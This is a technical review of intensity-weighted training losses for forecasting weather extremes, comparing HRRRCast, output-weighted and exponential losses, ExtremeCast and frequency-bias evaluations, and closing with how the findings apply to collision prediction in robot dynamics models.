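*Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes HRRRCast, a learned weather model for the United States. It was trained on nine years of data from HRRR, a physics-based model that US forecasters use for storms. Over 90% of the training samples are low-intensity, so ordinary squared error mostly rewards accuracy in calm or lightly wet conditions.

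The training loss multiplies the squared error for hourly precipitation and radar reflectivity by a weight that follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. The weight rises from about 1 for common values to 3 for rare ones, over a range of 4 to 10 standard deviations above normal. For reflectivity, which is the strength of the radar echo from rain or hail, the rise begins at about 20 dBZ. All other variables, including temperature and wind, keep ordinary squared error.

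Carpenter and colleagues tested the weight on a version of the model with a coarser, 6-km grid. They used the *fractions skill score*, which compares the forecast and observed shares of grid cells above a threshold in each neighbourhood (1 is perfect). Weighting raised the score for reflectivity at 20, 30 and 40 dBZ and for hourly rain at 0.6, 2.7 and 11.5 mm, especially after the first few forecast steps. A maximum weight of 3 generally gave the best scores for reflectivity, most clearly at the higher thresholds. For rain, maximum weights of 3 and 5 gave very similar scores. The scores are reported only as plotted curves, so the size of the gain at each threshold is uncertain.

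In 18-hour forecasts, however, a maximum weight of 5 moved the overall distribution of reflectivity much further from the reference than a maximum of 3 did. Carpenter and colleagues at first preferred a *softplus* weight, which keeps growing with intensity, but the model then produced unrealistically large reflectivity and rainfall, so they replaced it with the sigmoid, which has a maximum.

They conclude that the weight of 3 preserved skill on common events. The scores at 20 dBZ and 0.6 mm support this for light rain, but the comparison doesn't include overall error, false alarms or how often the model predicted storms. Even with the weight, the final 3-km model's skill on the heaviest rain (11.5 mm per hour) fell substantially after the first few forecast steps.

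Models for *nowcasting*, or predicting rain over the next few hours, have used far larger weights. *Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2017) proposed a weighted loss for radar data in which only 1.14% of pixels had rain of 10 to 30 mm per hour. Carpenter and colleagues cite later systems with weights of up to 800. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses weights from 1 to 10, which are closer to HRRRCast's.

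These are outcome weights, so they multiply the odds of heavy rain. If the true chance is 1%, a fully trained probability model would predict a 2.9% chance with a weight of 3 and an 89% chance with a weight of 800. Carpenter and colleagues report no test of a weight near 800, but the distortion they saw at 5 is a good reason to start with a small weight.

### Earlier losses for extremes

Rudy and Sapsis (2021), in *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, worked with two simulated fluid flows instead of weather. In one, they predicted bursts of energy dissipation, and in the other, the drag on a square cylinder. Their *output-weighted loss* divides each squared error by $p(y)$, which is how common the true value $y$ is in the data:

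$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{p(y)}$$

A value 1,000 times rarer than another therefore gets 1,000 times the weight. The weights cancel the frequencies, so every value in the observed range counts equally. If the inputs contain no information about the outcome, the best prediction is then the middle of the range. For example, if drag ranged from 2 standard deviations below average to 8 above, the model would always predict 3 above. In the experiments, networks with this loss overpredicted extremes, and in the first flow the problem worsened when they had to predict further ahead.

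To reduce false alarms, Rudy and Sapsis added a second term to the weight, $p(y)/p(\hat y)$, which is large when the model predicts a rarer value than the one that occurred. They also tested a *relative-entropy loss*, whose main term is

$$e^{\hat y}-e^{y}\,\hat y$$

All three losses lowered the error on rare events and raised it on common ones. The output-weighted loss gave the lowest error on rare events but raised the error on common ones the most, and the second term partly reversed this increase.

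Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues (2022), in *Global extreme heat forecasting using neural weather models*, used exponentials to forecast temperatures around the world up to 28 days ahead. Their model predicts all 28 days at once instead of step by step. The loss is the average of

$$a\,\bigl(e^{\hat y}-e^{y}\bigr)^2+b\,\bigl(e^{-\hat y}-e^{-y}\bigr)^2$$

where $y$ is the temperature's departure from normal, in standard deviations. One model, HeatNet, used only the first term, which emphasizes heat. Another, ExtNet, gave both terms equal weight and so emphasized heat and cold.

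HeatNet developed a large warm bias, which follows from the loss. Both its loss and the main term of the relative-entropy loss are lowest at

$$\hat y=\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{y}\bigr]$$

If the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best forecast under this loss is $\mu+\sigma^2/2$. When $\sigma$ is 1, that forecast is half a standard deviation too warm.

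ExtNet had no such bias because its loss pushes forecasts away from normal in both directions. With a variance of 0.75, for example, a true mean of 0.5 becomes a forecast of 0.84, and −0.5 becomes −0.84. Two weeks ahead, ExtNet forecast temperatures above the 95th percentile 4.5 times as often as the same network trained on squared error. Its overall error was almost unchanged, perhaps partly because Lopez-Gomez and colleagues started from the network trained on squared error and retrained it for fewer than three epochs.

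*ExtremeCast* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives extra weight only to underestimated extremes. Its loss, *Exloss*, is ordinary squared error unless the true value is in the top or bottom 10% and the forecast is not extreme enough. In that case, it multiplies the error by 100/81 before squaring, so the squared error counts about 1.5 times as much. The full system also sharpens the forecast with a diffusion model, which generates detail by gradually removing noise. *ExBooster* then stretches the range of values on the finished map, without any training.

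They scored five-day forecasts with the SEDI index, which combines the hit rate and the false alarm rate (1 is perfect):

| Version | Wind, above 90th percentile | Wind, above 99.5th percentile | Temperature, above 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.562 | 0.430 | 0.564 |
| Exloss | 0.642 | 0.516 | 0.622 |
| Exloss and ExBooster | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.641 |
| Diffusion and ExBooster, no Exloss | 0.679 | 0.578 | 0.695 |
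| All three | 0.693 | 0.606 | 0.711 |

Exloss alone gave a clear gain, but it added much less once the other two parts were in place. The full system's overall error was comparable to that of the best learned models. Xu and colleagues do not report overall error for each version, so the effect of Exloss itself on overall error is unknown.

### What has replaced them

A model trained on squared error to give a single forecast averages over possible futures, which smooths away extremes. Newer systems address this mainly by generating many possible futures, with weighting as a supplement. HRRRCast, for example, is a diffusion model that produces up to 18 forecasts at a time.

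Another option is to train the ensemble on the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), a proper score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. Carpenter and colleagues found that, for most variables, the spread of a CRPS-trained ensemble matched its errors better than the spread of HRRRCast's ensemble matched its own. But both ensembles were too confident about rain and reflectivity, the two variables for which extremes matter most. They kept the diffusion model because its storms look sharper and more coherent.

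Researchers can also weight the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by intensity while keeping it proper, so that it does not reward false probabilities. But if a model is too simple to fit everything, improving its forecasts of extremes can still worsen its other forecasts. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025), training with this loss improved forecasts of extreme winds in Britain but worsened those of moderate winds. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore uses a mixture of weighted and unweighted scores for training.

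### Better discrimination or more extreme forecasts

A model that underpredicts extremes can score better at high thresholds by raising its forecasts, even if it is no better at identifying which days will be extreme. *Frequency bias*, the number of times a model predicts an event divided by the number of times the event occurs, helps detect this. A value below 1 means underprediction.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, measured it for three learned models and HRES, the main physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. For record heat in 2022, they found:

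| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally had the lowest squared error on days when a record occurred. Aurora generally did best on a score that also counts false alarms. That score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it favours cautious models. Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from discrimination and found that the models had similar discrimination and differed mostly in calibration. Models trained with ordinary losses can therefore contain about as much information about extremes as a model that predicts them far more often.

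Rudy and Sapsis's results suggest that weighted losses mostly change the level of the forecasts. When they used the same threshold for predictions and outcomes, the weighted losses improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on both flows. They also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which allows a separate threshold for predictions, so raising or stretching all predictions does not change it. By that measure, the weighted losses helped only slightly with the rarest energy bursts at short range, and ordinary squared error was best in almost every case on the cylinder. For the cylinder task, an engineer could have kept the ordinary model and lowered its alarm threshold.

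ExBooster stretches the forecast values but keeps their order, so the windiest place on a map stays the windiest. Adding it to Exloss still raised the SEDI index for the strongest winds from 0.516 to 0.577, a gain about 70% as large as the one from Exloss itself. An increase in that index is therefore weak evidence of better discrimination.

The same doubt applies to HRRRCast. When the neighbourhood is a single grid cell, the fractions skill score equals F1, so it can rise when an underpredicting model predicts more storms. The weight made the model predict strong echoes more often. Without frequency bias or false alarms for the weighted and unweighted versions, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from predicting them more often.

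A model whose frequency bias is below 1 can still score better by predicting heavy rain more often, even if its predictions become less precise. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports biases of 0.35 and 0.21 at two heavy-rain thresholds and concludes that its improvement over a rival model did not come from overprediction. The rival's biases were 0.23 and 0.10, so the new model predicts heavy rain more often. Suppose that raising the bias from 0.10 to 0.21 lowered precision from 50% to 40%. The *critical success index* (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms) would still rise from 0.048 to 0.075. The paper's better scores at every neighbourhood size are consistent with a real improvement, but the bias figures do not prove one.

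The heat forecasts are the best evidence for some improvement in discrimination. ExtNet's forecasts correlated better with actual temperatures on hot days than the forecasts of the network trained on squared error did, and raising or stretching all forecasts equally would not change that correlation. ExtNet also did better when Lopez-Gomez and colleagues accounted for false alarms by scoring every case in which either the forecast or the actual temperature was above the 95th percentile.

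Some developers now directly control how often their models predict extremes. *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* (2026) tunes its weighted rainfall loss with a penalty that grows as frequency bias, the ratio of predicted to observed events, moves away from 1. This prevents the model from predicting far too many events, but a model with a bias of 1 can still predict storms in the wrong places.

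### From storms to collisions

In weather models, giving extremes more weight in training often compensates for the smoothing that occurs when a model outputs a single forecast. A dynamics model that outputs a separate probability for collisions does not have this smoothing problem, so the weather results are more relevant to dynamics models that predict a single next state.

Weather models also have far more examples of extremes to train on than robot models do. Each hourly map in HRRRCast has about 1.9 million grid cells, so an event that affects 0.1% of them provides about 1,900 examples, although neighbouring cells are not independent. A robot's log may contain ten falls, which a large network can memorize.

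Rain and heat vary along a scale, so a model can learn about extreme values from moderately high ones. A collision, by contrast, may differ from a near miss by only a few centimetres. Rudy and Sapsis warn that their relative-entropy loss may be a poor choice when rare events are not much larger in magnitude than common ones. Weighting collisions by intensity would therefore require a suitable measure of danger, such as impact force, and even that would give near misses no extra weight.

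Rudy and Sapsis also caution against using their losses to train models that run step by step, because larger errors on common transitions build up over a long forecast. HRRRCast offers partial evidence against this concern, since its weighted versions kept their advantage as forecasts grew longer. But its weight was only 3 and applied to two variables, whereas Rudy and Sapsis's weights could reach the thousands.

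An exaggerated forecast is harder to correct when a planner uses it to choose actions. A weather service can compare months of forecasts with what happened and adjust for the bias, and the adjustment does not change the weather. When engineers correct a dynamics model's hazard predictions, the planner may choose different routes, where the correction may no longer hold.
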